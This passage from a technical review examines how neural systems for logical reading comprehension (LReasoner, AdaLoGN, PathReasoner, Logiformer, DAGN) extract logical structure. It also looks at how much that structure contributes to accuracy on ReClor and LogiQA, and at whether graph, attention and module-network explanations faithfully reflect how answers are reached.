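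Adding every possible inference would fill the graph with irrelevant edges, so AdaLoGN scores each proposal. It averages the vectors of the units involved into one vector $\mathbf{h}_\varepsilon$, joins this to the option's vector $\mathbf{g}_o$, and computes

$$r_\varepsilon = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot[\mathbf{h}_\varepsilon ; \mathbf{g}_o] + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Proposals that score above 0.6 enter the graph. On the development questions, that was 19.57% of them for ReClor and 4.86% for LogiQA. The units then exchange messages, which changes their vectors, and AdaLoGN goes back to the original graph and scores all the proposals again.

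This score measures relevance, not truth. The formula doesn't include which rule produced the proposal, so a valid syllogism and an invalid adjacency inference over the same three units get the same score. A reader can list the inferences that entered the graph and check each one against the rules, but a number computed from hidden vectors determines which inferences enter.

### Rewriting the training questions

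A model that follows the logic of a passage should give the same answer when someone rewords the passage without changing its meaning. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PathReasoner*, tested this by replacing connectives in some ReClor questions with equivalents, for instance "not … unless" with "only if". RoBERTa's accuracy on these questions fell from 55.0% to 48.5%. The researchers attributed the problem to a shortage of training questions and used logic to generate more.

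PathReasoner represents each sentence as an *atom*, a connective with one or two clauses. It sorts over 100 connectives into four classes: causes ("because"), sufficient conditions ("if"), necessary conditions ("only if", "unless") and plain facts. In the golf passage, Paula will visit the dentist only if Bill goes golfing, Bill won't go unless Damien does, and Damien isn't going. From these the program derives further atoms, such as "if Damien doesn't go golfing, Paula won't visit the dentist". It then looks for other combinations of atoms from which its rules can recover the original ones, and writes each combination as a new passage with the same question and options.

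PathReasoner filters the rewritten questions with a RoBERTa model trained on the original questions, keeping each one only if the model answers it correctly with confidence above 0.9. This should catch garbled text, but it is a weak test of equivalence, since RoBERTa can answer many ReClor questions correctly without being given the passage.

Equivalence needs testing because the printed rules for necessary conditions conflict. NA(A, B) denotes an "only if" atom. One rule turns it into "if not A, then not B", which is correct only when A is the necessary condition. Another infers B from A and NA(A, B), which is correct only when B is the necessary condition. Depending on the reading, the program can conclude that Bill won't golf if Paula skips the dentist, or infer from Bill's golfing that Paula will go. The passage supports neither conclusion. Checking that the original atoms can be recovered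 doesn't guard against this, because the check uses the same rules.

All of this happens before PathReasoner answers any test question. To answer one, it splits the passage into atoms and passes them to a network that mixes information within each atom and between atoms that share a clause. Xu and colleagues call the sequence of atoms a reasoning path, but it contains the premises and an answer option, with no derived steps between them.

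### Valid rules and false premises

Applying contraposition and transitivity to true statements always gives true conclusions, but applying them to a false statement can produce more false ones. The weak point is therefore the step that extracts the initial statements from the text.

LReasoner can treat one phrase as implying another even without a keyword such as "if", whenever a verb in the active voice connects them. In one ReClor question, everyone sitting in a golf clubhouse had registered for a beginner's lesson, Gerald, Robert and Shirley were sitting there, and no accomplished golfer would register for such a lesson. None of these sentences contains an "if", but the active-verb rule correctly turns the first into "if sitting in the clubhouse, then registered". LReasoner then derives that the three are not accomplished golfers.

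But the rule doesn't check for the word "everyone", so it would also turn "Some nurses work nights" into "if someone is a nurse, they work nights". If we also know that everyone who works nights gets a bonus, it follows by transitivity that every nurse gets a bonus, and by contraposition that anyone without a bonus is not a nurse. Both steps are valid, but the conclusions are unsupported because the original sentence was only about some nurses.

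The keyword list causes similar errors. Wang and colleagues translate "not β unless α" as α → β, so the golf passage would wrongly imply that Bill goes if Damien does. They also translate "α in order for β" as α → β. "The shop must cut prices in order for sales to rise" makes price cuts necessary for higher sales, but the formula makes them sufficient. Options A, C and D of the typing question confuse necessary and sufficient conditions in the same way.

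Wang and colleagues annotated 50 validation questions by hand and found that LReasoner had recovered only 65.9% of the symbols and 48.9% of the logical statements. The program can't derive a conclusion that needs two statements if either is missing. If the misses were independent, it would have both about a quarter of the time. These figures don't measure how many of the extracted statements were wrong.

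Xu and colleagues report a much higher figure for PathReasoner, which extracted 95.27% of 148 sentences correctly. Its task is easier, because it only finds the connective and splits the sentence there. It treats a sentence without a recognised connective as a fact. About 60% of the atoms in ReClor are facts, so the clubhouse sentence about "everyone" would probably be one too, and the rules could not connect it to anything as a conditional.

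For AdaLoGN, Li and colleagues examined 50 wrongly answered questions from each development set and recorded every source of error they found:

| Source of error | ReClor | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Building the original graph | 38% | 36% |
| Choosing which inferences to add | 18% | 22% |
| Logic too weak for the question | 20% | 18% |
| Other, probably in the neural network | 46% | 40% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one wrong answer can have several sources. Many of the questions in the third row depended on quantifiers such as "some" and "most", which rules about "if" and "not" cannot handle. If the network did not contribute to the errors outside the last row, then 54% of the ReClor errors and 60% of the LogiQA errors came entirely from the graph and the inferences, where a careful reader might have spotted them. But the graph would sometimes have been incomplete, because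 AdaLoGN saves memory by limiting each graph to 25 units and 50 edges. In longer passages, it merges units at random or deletes edges to stay within those limits.

*Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows LReasoner's three steps and even uses the typing question as its example, but a large language model now extracts the symbols and statements and later translates the derived formulas back into English. Ordinary program code still applies the rules. When Liu, Xu and colleagues checked each step on a set of reasoning problems called FOLIO, they found extraction errors in 40% of the problems, translation errors in about 5%, and none in applying the rules.

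One common extraction error is to give two different statements the same symbol. Xu and colleagues analyse a failure in which PathReasoner does this, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *IFDNS* that *Logic-of-Thought* reduced both "Bob is white" and "all white people" to the same symbol, "white". Their system gives statements with different subjects or quantifiers different symbols, and has the language model criticise and revise its extraction three times. Separate symbols prevent false links between statements but can also block true ones. In one of their examples, "something chases the bald eagle" and "the lion chases the bald eagle" become two unrelated symbols, so a rule about anything that chases the eagle no longer applies to the lion unless the language model makes the connection itself. A logic with quantifiers allows this connection to be derived formally, which is one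 reason other researchers translate whole questions into such a logic for an external solver.

A language model can also correct a mistake when it translates a formula back into English. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a faulty formula led to a conclusion about animals in general, when the passage supported one only about great apes. The model corrected the error in its translation. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it does improve accuracy. But the sentence no longer matches the formula, so a person who follows the derivation cannot tell where the sentence came from.

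Li and colleagues reviewed only wrong answers, so their review can't show how often a faulty extraction goes with a right answer. Liu and colleagues' published percentages for FOLIO, which correspond to 135 problems, do show this. The final answer was right in 63 of 81 cases (78%) when the extraction was correct, and in 40 of 54 (74%) when it was wrong. The language model always had the original passage, so it could reach the answer without the derived sentences. A mistake in the formulas would therefore have given a reader very little reason to think the answer was wrong.

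## How much accuracy the logical structure adds

The graph and rule systems all beat the plain pretrained model they build on. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the versions that use RoBERTa-large. ReClor's hard questions are those that simpler models could not reliably guess from the options alone.

| System | ReClor | ReClor, hard | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
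| DAGN, 2021 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 38.7 |
| FocalReasoner | 58.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| AdaLoGN | 60.2 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
| DAGN, 2022 | 61.0 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| LReasoner | 62.4 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Logiformer | 63.5 | 51.3 | 42.6 |
| PathReasoner | 64.1 | 50.9 | 45.0 |

The RoBERTa baseline for LogiQA looks too low. Huang and colleagues list a score of 35.3% on LogiQA for a RoBERTa trained on that dataset, but their RoBERTa trained only on ReClor scored 37.9%. Some of the apparent gain on LogiQA may therefore come from a poorly trained baseline.

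Besides using logical structure, the systems have more layers than RoBERTa, and some train on extra examples. To separate these effects, researchers run *ablations*, in which they remove or alter one part, retrain the system and compare the scores.

| System and questions | Version | Accuracy (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGN, 500 ReClor development questions | complete | 65.2 | |
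| | no graph | 64.0 | −6 |
| | every unit linked to every other | 61.6 | −18 |
| Logiformer, 1,000 ReClor test questions | complete | 63.5 | |
| | no logical graph | 59.9 | −36 |
| | no attention bias from either graph | 61.6 | −19 |
| | no bias from conditions, results and negations | 63.3 | −2 |
| AdaLoGN, 1,000 ReClor test questions | complete | 60.2 | |
| | no inferred relations | 59.5 | −7 |
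| | all inferred relations | 58.8 | −14 |
| LReasoner, 1,000 ReClor test questions | plain RoBERTa | 55.6 | |
| | derived sentences only | 58.3 | +27 |
| | contrastive training only | 61.0 | +54 |
| | both | 62.4 | +68 |

### Logic and other sources of gain

Most of LReasoner's gain comes from contrastive training on altered passages. Wang and colleagues tested whether the alterations had to be logical. Altering an extracted logical statement raised accuracy by 5.4 points, to 61.0%. Deleting a random sentence instead gave 58.9%, and substituting another question's passage gave 58.2%. Random deletion therefore achieves 3.3 of the 5.4 points, and logical alteration adds the other 2.1. The derived sentences, which are the part a reader can inspect, add 2.7 points to plain RoBERTa but only 1.4 when contrastive training is already used.

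AdaLoGN's results are odder. Adding all the inferences gave the lowest score of the three versions, though it should have given the highest if the inferences themselves helped. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the system has to choose the relevant inferences. When they removed only adjacency-transmission, the one rule that is not logically valid, accuracy fell to 59.4%. That was eight fewer correct answers, compared with seven fewer when they also removed both valid rules, so the valid rules added no measurable accuracy on ReClor.

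The rules may have helped a little on LogiQA, where AdaLoGN answered 5 fewer of 651 questions correctly without the invalid rule and 11 fewer without any rules. On ReClor, a purely neural component mattered more than the rules. It lets each unit of an answer option draw on the whole passage at once, as well as on its neighbours in the graph. Without this component, AdaLoGN scored 57.6%.

The contribution of PathReasoner's rewritten training questions is hard to isolate because it varies with the model and the dataset. On ReClor, Xu and colleagues found that the questions raised the complete system's accuracy from 60.4% to 64.1%, but plain RoBERTa's only from 55.6% to 56.2%. On LogiQA, plain RoBERTa gained almost four points and the complete system gained two.

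### What a gap of six questions can mean

The 1.2 points that DAGN loses without its graph amount to six questions out of 500. A different set of 500 questions would have given somewhat different scores, and the *standard error* estimates how different. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.652 \times 0.348}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two percentage points. On ReClor's 1,000 test questions it is about 1.5 points.

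This doesn't settle whether the graph helped, because both versions of DAGN answered the same 500 questions. An easier set would have raised both scores and might have left the gap unchanged. The informative questions are those that only one version gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the complete system gets right, and $c$ the number that only the reduced system gets right. If the missing part made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$, like a coin toss. A *paired test* calculates the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$ did. By convention, researchers call the gap significant if this probability is below 5%.

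For DAGN, $b - c = 6$. If the disagreements split 6 to 0, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided 3% of the time. The figure rises to 7% for a 7 to 1 split and 33% for a 16 to 10 split. The gap is therefore not statistically significant if there was even one question that only the reduced system got right.

None of the papers on DAGN, LReasoner, AdaLoGN, Logiformer and PathReasoner gives $b$ and $c$, or a paired test, for its ablations. Huang and colleagues explain that the answers to ReClor's test questions are secret and that researchers submit their predictions to a public leaderboard for scoring, which partly excuses the omission. But the answers to the 500 development questions are available, so researchers could have run a paired test on those.

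The published gaps still limit what a paired test could find. For larger numbers, the usual version (McNemar's test) calls a gap significant if

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} > 3.84$$

Since $b-c$ is known, this gives the largest number of disagreements at which each gap on the 1,000 test questions would count:

| Comparison | Gap in questions | Significant up to about |
|---|---|---|
| LReasoner: contrastive training or none | 54 | 730 disagreements |
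| DAGN, 2022: extracted or random links | 51 | 650 |
| Logiformer: with or without the logical graph | 36 | 320 |
| LReasoner: derived sentences or none | 27 | 175 |
| Logiformer: with or without both biases | 19 | 85 |
| LReasoner: derived sentences on top of contrastive training | 14 | 45 |
| AdaLoGN: selected inferences or none | 7 | 9 |

Two systems with 60% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 480 questions. Two versions of one system should disagree less often because both start from the same RoBERTa model. The top two gaps are therefore statistically significant, and the third probably is too. The fourth may or may not be. The fifth and sixth would be significant only if two separately trained networks agreed on more than 90% of the questions, which seems unlikely when each gets nearly 40% wrong.

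AdaLoGN's gap can't be significant at the 5% level. Its scores on the easy and hard sets show that, with the inferences, it answered nine more easy questions correctly and two fewer hard ones. The versions with and without the inferences therefore disagreed on at least 11 questions, and even with only 11, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would come up by chance 6.5% of the time. Logiformer's smallest gap came from removing the bias from conditions, results and negations. Without it, the system answered ten fewer easy questions correctly and eight more hard ones, which raised its hard-set score from 51.3% to 52.7%. If anything, the bias helped on the easy questions, which a model can often guess without reading the passage.

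A paired test accounts for chance in which questions appear, but not for chance in training, since the same network trained twice from different random starting points will give different answers. LReasoner gives some idea of how large this variation can be. Its original score on ReClor was 62.4%, but a rerun by the team behind another system, MERIt, got 58.3%. The difference of 41 questions is larger than most of the gaps above. Whether graphs and contrastive training work well together also depends on which score is used for comparison. Huang and colleagues combined DAGN's graph with LReasoner's training and got 61.9%, which is 3.6 points better than the rerun and half a point worse than the original.

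Li and colleagues trained AdaLoGN three times but reported the best of the three results on the development set. The best of three runs is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. They compared their best result with scores other groups had obtained under their own rules.

### Removing structure without removing parameters

Removing Logiformer's logical graph also removes a trained five-layer attention network, so the loss of 3.6 points might come entirely from the lost capacity. A cleaner experiment keeps every layer and sets only the matrix of links to zero, so that the network has to infer which units belong together. Doing this to both graphs lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on ReClor and 2.6 on LogiQA, while zeroing only the matrix of conditions, results and negations lowered it by 0.2 and 1.1.

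Without either bias, Logiformer still scored 61.6% on ReClor, six points above RoBERTa. It therefore kept about three quarters of its gain without information about which clause was the condition for which, though some structure remained because the program still split the text at connectives. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that connecting all the units helps by itself. Logiformer lost 3.1 points, more than it lost without the biases, when they removed a component that has no logical structure and lets the question sentence draw on the rest of the text.

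The 2022 version of DAGN shows that the cruder kind of ablation can be misleading. Without graph reasoning, it scored 52.0% on the test questions, worse than plain RoBERTa. If the ablation had only removed the benefit of graph reasoning, the score should have dropped to roughly RoBERTa's level, so it must have damaged something else. Huang and colleagues mention that it also removed the step that merges the graph's output with RoBERTa's. On the development questions, this ablated version scored 55.2%, whereas the 2021 system without its graph scored 64.0%.

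The best evidence that extracted structure improves accuracy comes from an experiment in the same paper. Huang and colleagues kept the graph network but replaced the extracted links with random ones, and accuracy fell from 61.0% to 55.9%, almost exactly RoBERTa's score. The change removes no parameters, and the gap is too large for chance disagreements to explain.

It may still overstate the value of the links. When DAGN averages over a unit's neighbours, it gives each neighbour the same weight whichever unit is receiving. If every unit is linked to every other, they all receive nearly the same average, which blurs the differences between them. That alone could explain why the fully linked version scored only 56.1%. Random links would have a similar effect if there were many of them. Logiformer also links every unit to every other, but its attention lets each unit weight the others differently,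 and it does well. A fairer control for DAGN would give each question the graph of another question of similar length, which would misplace the links while keeping their number about the same.

### Which questions gain

If logical structure works as intended, it should help most with questions like the typing question, which ReClor classifies as Implication. The next table compares LReasoner with ALBERT, the stronger pretrained model that Wang and colleagues used for this analysis. It also compares Logiformer with a version of itself that lacks the logical graph. The number of questions of each type can be worked out from the percentages.

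| Type | Questions | ALBERT | LReasoner on ALBERT | Logiformer, no logical graph | Logiformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 46 | 43.8 | 54.3 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| Match the Structure | 30 | 56.7 | 86.7 | | |
| Dispute | 30 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Most Strongly Supported | 56 | 58.9 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 66.1 |
| Identify a Flaw | 117 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Weaken | 113 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
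| Role | 32 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 75.0 |

LReasoner's largest gain is on Match the Structure, where the test-taker has to find an argument of the same form as the one in the passage. That makes sense for a system trained on logical form. The gain is nine questions out of 30, and a paired test would find it significant however the two systems' disagreements were split, with a p-value between 0.004 and 0.049. But this is the largest gain among ReClor's 17 question types, and with that many comparisons, about one should pass the 5% threshold by luck.

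LReasoner lost six questions on Weaken. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't suit this type. This is because the rules derive statements that follow from the passage, while the right option is a new fact that counts against the argument.

Logiformer's logical graph helped it answer only two more of the 46 Implication questions correctly. The graph helped far more with Dispute questions, which ask what two speakers disagree about. Adding structure raised accuracy on Flaw questions in LReasoner but lowered it in Logiformer, and the effects were reversed for Weaken and Role questions. Xu and colleagues attribute Logiformer's loss on Flaw questions to poor handling of questions with a negative sense, but that explanation would apply equally to Weaken questions, where the logical graph helped.

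### Whether attention can replace the graph

Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, asked whether a pretrained model needs a graph. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph of Wikipedia. For example, one question is which river the hotel where Rand Paul announced his presidential campaign is on. The hotel's name, the Galt House in Louisville, is in one paragraph, and its location on the Ohio River is in another. Their program built a graph in which each node was an occurrence of a name, and linked two nodes if they had the same name or were in the same sentence.

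When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa along with the rest of the system, the graph made almost no difference. The system got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right for 45.9% of questions with the graph and 46.0% without it. When they froze RoBERTa, the graph raised the score from 32.3% to 36.5%, but two ordinary attention layers without the graph raised it almost as much, to 36.2%.

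Shao and colleagues explain this with the formula for *graph attention*. Node $i$ draws on its neighbour $j$ with weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} e^{\beta_{ik}}}$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is a learned score and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. If $N(i)$ contains every node, this is ordinary self-attention. All the graph does is forbid some pairs, and a network with enough training can learn to give those pairs weights close to zero. Shao and colleagues also looked at attention inside the pretrained model and found that it already linked names to each other. It linked pronouns and job titles to names as well, which the graph did not.

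Logiformer's ablation supports the same conclusion, since most of its gain remained after Xu and colleagues removed the links. But HotpotQA is a favourable case for attention because its graph records shared names, which pretrained models handle well. A logic graph records words like "if" and "not", which RoBERTa handled badly. ReClor also has only 4,638 training questions, and a hand-built graph is most useful when there are too few examples for the network to learn the pattern itself.

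There is some direct evidence that structure makes models more sensitive to logical connectives. Xu and colleagues broke the logic of ReClor passages by adding, deleting or changing connectives. RoBERTa's answers changed in 22% of cases and PathReasoner's in 72%. Swapping in equivalent connectives lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 6.5 points and PathReasoner's by only 1.5. But PathReasoner had been trained on rewordings of this kind, so its stability could come from the extra examples. Its sensitivity to broken logic also doesn't show that it understood the changes, because a model that switched its answer at random would appear sensitive too.

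DAGN's graph also seems to help on unfamiliar material. Huang and colleagues trained systems on LogiQA and tested them, with no further training, on MuTual, where the task is to choose the next line of a dialogue from four candidates. RoBERTa scored 26%, about chance, and DAGN scored 58%. When the systems were trained on ReClor instead, RoBERTa scored 41% and DAGN 49%. DAGN did better both times, but the first gap is so much larger than the second that a replication would be useful.

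### Large models without a graph

By 2024, the argument over a few points on ReClor mattered much less in practice. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4, which had no clause graph or rules, answered 84.4% of ReClor's development questions correctly, against 70.4% for PathReasoner. On LogiQA's test questions, GPT-4 scored 58.4% and PathReasoner 45.0%. Models have since scored nearly perfectly on the LSAT's own logical-reasoning questions. Researchers now use questions from ReClor and LogiQA in other work. The benchmark in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, for example, uses 1,000 questions from each to train programs that predict whether a model's answer is right.

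Newer tests show the same progress. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports scores for three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 200 questions from each of seven existing logic benchmarks. All three scored at least 97% on three of the benchmarks and between 69% and 87% on the other four. They scored about 85% on FOLIO, one of those four. But an audit found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's logical formulas, and correcting the answer key changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points, so answers marked wrong on FOLIO may be correct.

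These results suggest that adding a clause graph to a current model would help little on short exam arguments, though they don't test this. LReasoner corrected about 15% of RoBERTa's errors on ReClor and 13% of ALBERT's. If extracted structure corrected a similar share of errors for a model that gets 95% of questions right, accuracy would rise by less than one point.

The weakness these systems were meant to fix has also changed. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. The models were nearly perfect where formal logic and common sense agree, as in contraposition, but tended to follow the formal rule where the two conflict. For instance, classical logic allows the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional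 with a false first half counts as true. Most people would reject this inference, but the reasoning models almost always accepted it. Adding more rules about "if" and "not" would not help a model that already applies them too literally.

Explicit structure still raises accuracy a great deal when a problem has too many possible cases to work through in words. The hardest part of *HyperLogic* has 100 such problems, each described in about 8,700 Chinese characters. None of the seven models tested got more than 16% right by answering directly. All seven improved by 17 to 40 percentage points when they could write and run their own code, including code that calls logic solvers. Claude Opus 5 rose from 15.6% to 55.7%. Adding a ready-made library for stating logic problems raised accuracy further for five models and lowered it for two, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 26% to 20%.

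## Whether the visible structure decided the answer

A logic graph can raise a system's average accuracy without being the reason for any particular answer, because the part of the network that scores the options doesn't depend on the graph alone. In DAGN, Huang and colleagues also feed the scorer RoBERTa's own vector for the opening marker, which never passes through the graph. In Logiformer, Xu and colleagues compute the token vectors for the scorer as

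$$V = \mathrm{LN}\big(V_t + \lambda V_{\text{syn}} + (1-\lambda)V_{\text{log}}\big)$$

$V_t$ contains RoBERTa's token vectors, $V_{\text{syn}}$ and $V_{\text{log}}$ come from the syntax graph and the logical graph, and LN rescales the sum. The gate $\lambda$ divides the weight between the two graphs but doesn't reduce the weight on RoBERTa's vectors. Training can therefore produce a network whose answers depend almost entirely on $V_t$. For the typing question, such a network might choose B because of the phrase "at least some", and the researchers could still print a correct graph beside the answer.

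### Systems with the wrong graph

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, make this argument about systems that use a *knowledge graph*, a large network of general facts such as "a child can be in a classroom". For each question and answer option, the system looks up facts that connect the concepts mentioned. A graph network turns these facts into one vector, a pretrained language model turns the text into another, and a final layer scores the option from both. An explanation made of facts from the graph leaves out the language model's contribution to the score. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) gives the same reason for calling such explanations incomplete.

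Aglionby and Teufel measured how much the graph matters by giving each question the graph of a different question. They tested two systems, QA-GNN and MHGRN, on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing scores 20%, and OpenBookQA, where it scores 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| | CommonsenseQA, right graph | CommonsenseQA, wrong graph | OpenBookQA, right graph | OpenBookQA, wrong graph |
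|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| QA-GNN, no text vector in the final layer | 64.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| QA-GNN, language model also frozen | 30.5 | 19.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| MHGRN | 69.7 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| MHGRN, no text vector in the final layer | 24.7 | 19.6 | 42.6 | 32.0 |
| MHGRN, language model also frozen | 24.5 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 36.0 |

The wrong graph made no significant difference to either unmodified system. Removing the text vector from the final layer was enough to make MHGRN depend on its graph, because MHGRN otherwise uses the text only to weigh paths through the graph. QA-GNN also inserts the text vector into the graph as an extra node, so information from the text still reached the answer until the researchers froze the language model. These changes lowered accuracy by between 22 and 45 points.

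Aglionby and Teufel retrained the systems on the wrong graphs, so the systems could learn to ignore the graphs. The experiment therefore shows that these systems don't need the graphs to reach their usual accuracy, but a system trained on the right graphs might still use them.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, avoided this problem. They trained MHGRN and a simpler system, RN, on an existing knowledge graph called ConceptNet, froze them, and only then altered the graph. Four of their alterations are simple: swapping the relation labels of random edges, giving each edge the least plausible label, moving one end of each edge to an unconnected concept, and deleting all but ten edges. For the fifth, a program learned by trial and error which label changes would make the graph less plausible while keeping accuracy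 high. The researchers also tried replacing the graph vector with zeros. Accuracy in percent:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model only) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Labels swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Implausible labels | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
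| Edges moved | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Labels chosen by the trained program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the systems kept nearly all of their gain over the plain language model when only ten edges were left in ConceptNet, so the facts in the graph can't account for that gain. More than half of the gain remained even with zeros in place of the graph vector.

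On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple alteration wiped out most or all of the gain, so the frozen systems did use something in the original graph. The trained program preserved slightly more than half of the gain, although a separate model rated its edges as far less plausible than the originals (0.32 against 0.94 on average). Because the program was trained to find changes that preserve accuracy, this result shows that a graph can be nonsense to a person and still useful to the network, but not that the network ignores ordinary errors.

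Raman and colleagues point out that robustness to a noisy graph can be useful, since clean graphs are often impractical to obtain. This applies to logic graphs too. LReasoner recovered only about half of the logical statements in a sample of ReClor questions, so a network that relied completely on such extractions would often go wrong. But this robustness also makes the graph less useful for finding mistakes, because an incorrect edge then gives a reader little reason to doubt the answer.

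### Accuracy gains and attention maps

An accuracy gain can come from something much cruder than the reasoning a person sees in the graph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, pruned three graph networks for commonsense questions and found that they could discard the vectors representing the nodes' concepts without losing accuracy, while the edge types mattered more. They then built a replacement in which every node and edge holds a single number. A small network assigns each edge a value between 0 and 1 based on its relation and the kinds of node at its ends. The nodes add up these values, and the system adds the total to the language model's score for the answer option.

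This weighted edge counter has about 3,000 trainable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network, and it beat the existing graph networks on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It has no information about which concepts an edge connects, except whether they come from the question or the option. The larger networks' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they follow a path from one fact to the next, though the result doesn't prove that they only count edges.

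Researchers often offer attention weights as evidence of how a network reached its answer. In *KagNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) write that attention scores make their commonsense system "transparent and interpretable", and Xu and colleagues make a similar claim for Logiformer. But the weights Xu and colleagues print come from the last of five layers, where each unit's vector already contains information from the other units.

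Attention maps can also look different when the computation is effectively the same. In the typing passage, units 2 and 3 both state that someone cannot use a computer. Suppose the network represents both by the same vector $\mathbf{v}$. A unit that gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.1 receives $0.6\mathbf{v}$ from the two together, and it would receive the same if the weights were swapped. But the first map would suggest that the network relied on the sentence about keyboarding, and the swapped map would suggest that it relied on the sentence about essays.

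Raman and colleagues asked people to judge explanations based on attention. They sampled test questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the path with the highest attention for each option. Three people rated whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and option. The table gives the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | CommonsenseQA, makes sense | CommonsenseQA, relevant | OpenBookQA, makes sense | OpenBookQA, relevant |
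|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Graph altered by the trained program | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One question asked what type of cards James chose when he wanted to be more personal and decided not to print them. The alteration turned a sensible path, "print is the antonym of handwritten", into a nonsensical one, "print does not desire handwritten". But on average people rated the original paths hardly more relevant than the altered ones. The study is small, and the raters agreed only slightly. They also rated paths for the wrong options, which may have had no relevant path, so some of the low ratings may not be due to attention.

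There are better ways to explain a graph network. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effect of small changes to the graph. If $F$ is the network's output, $p$ the output that the explanation predicts, $G$ the graph and $G'$ a slightly altered copy, the explanation's unfaithfulness is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((p(G)-p(G')) - (F(G)-F(G'))\big)^2\Big]$$

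where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many alterations. If the explanation predicts that a change will lower the output by 2 and the output actually falls by 0.5, that change contributes $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The researchers found that existing methods, which highlight an important part of the graph, could be quite unfaithful by this measure, and designed one that scored much better. But even an explanation with $\Delta = 0$ would cover only the graph network. It would leave out anything that reached DAGN's or Logiformer's scorer directly from the text.

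### Modules that don't do their jobs

A *neural module network* breaks a question into a program of named steps, each carried out by a small neural network called a module. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, one module should find the dogs, another should filter out those that aren't black, and a third should count. The program then compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. Such a program looks easier to inspect than a graph of clauses because each step has a name and an output.

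*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did what their names suggest. It used NLVR2, where the system decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, and DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. For 536 NLVR2 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The researchers supplied the correct program, so a bad program couldn't cause a wrong selection.

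An F1 score measured the match by combining the share of a module's selections that were right with the share of the correct objects that the module found. A perfect system would have scored about 0.89, because an earlier component that proposes objects missed some.

| System on NLVR2 | Accuracy (%) | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | |
| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
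| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden from each module | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with extra training for two modules but no hidden words | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with hidden words and extra training | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network had by far the worst intermediate outputs. Its counter received the objects' visual features as well as the earlier modules' probabilities, so it could do those modules' work itself. In one case, the "find" module produced meaningless probabilities for most objects, yet the counter returned the correct number, three. This is the same kind of bypass as in the graph systems, even though the program appears to pass everything from one step to the next.

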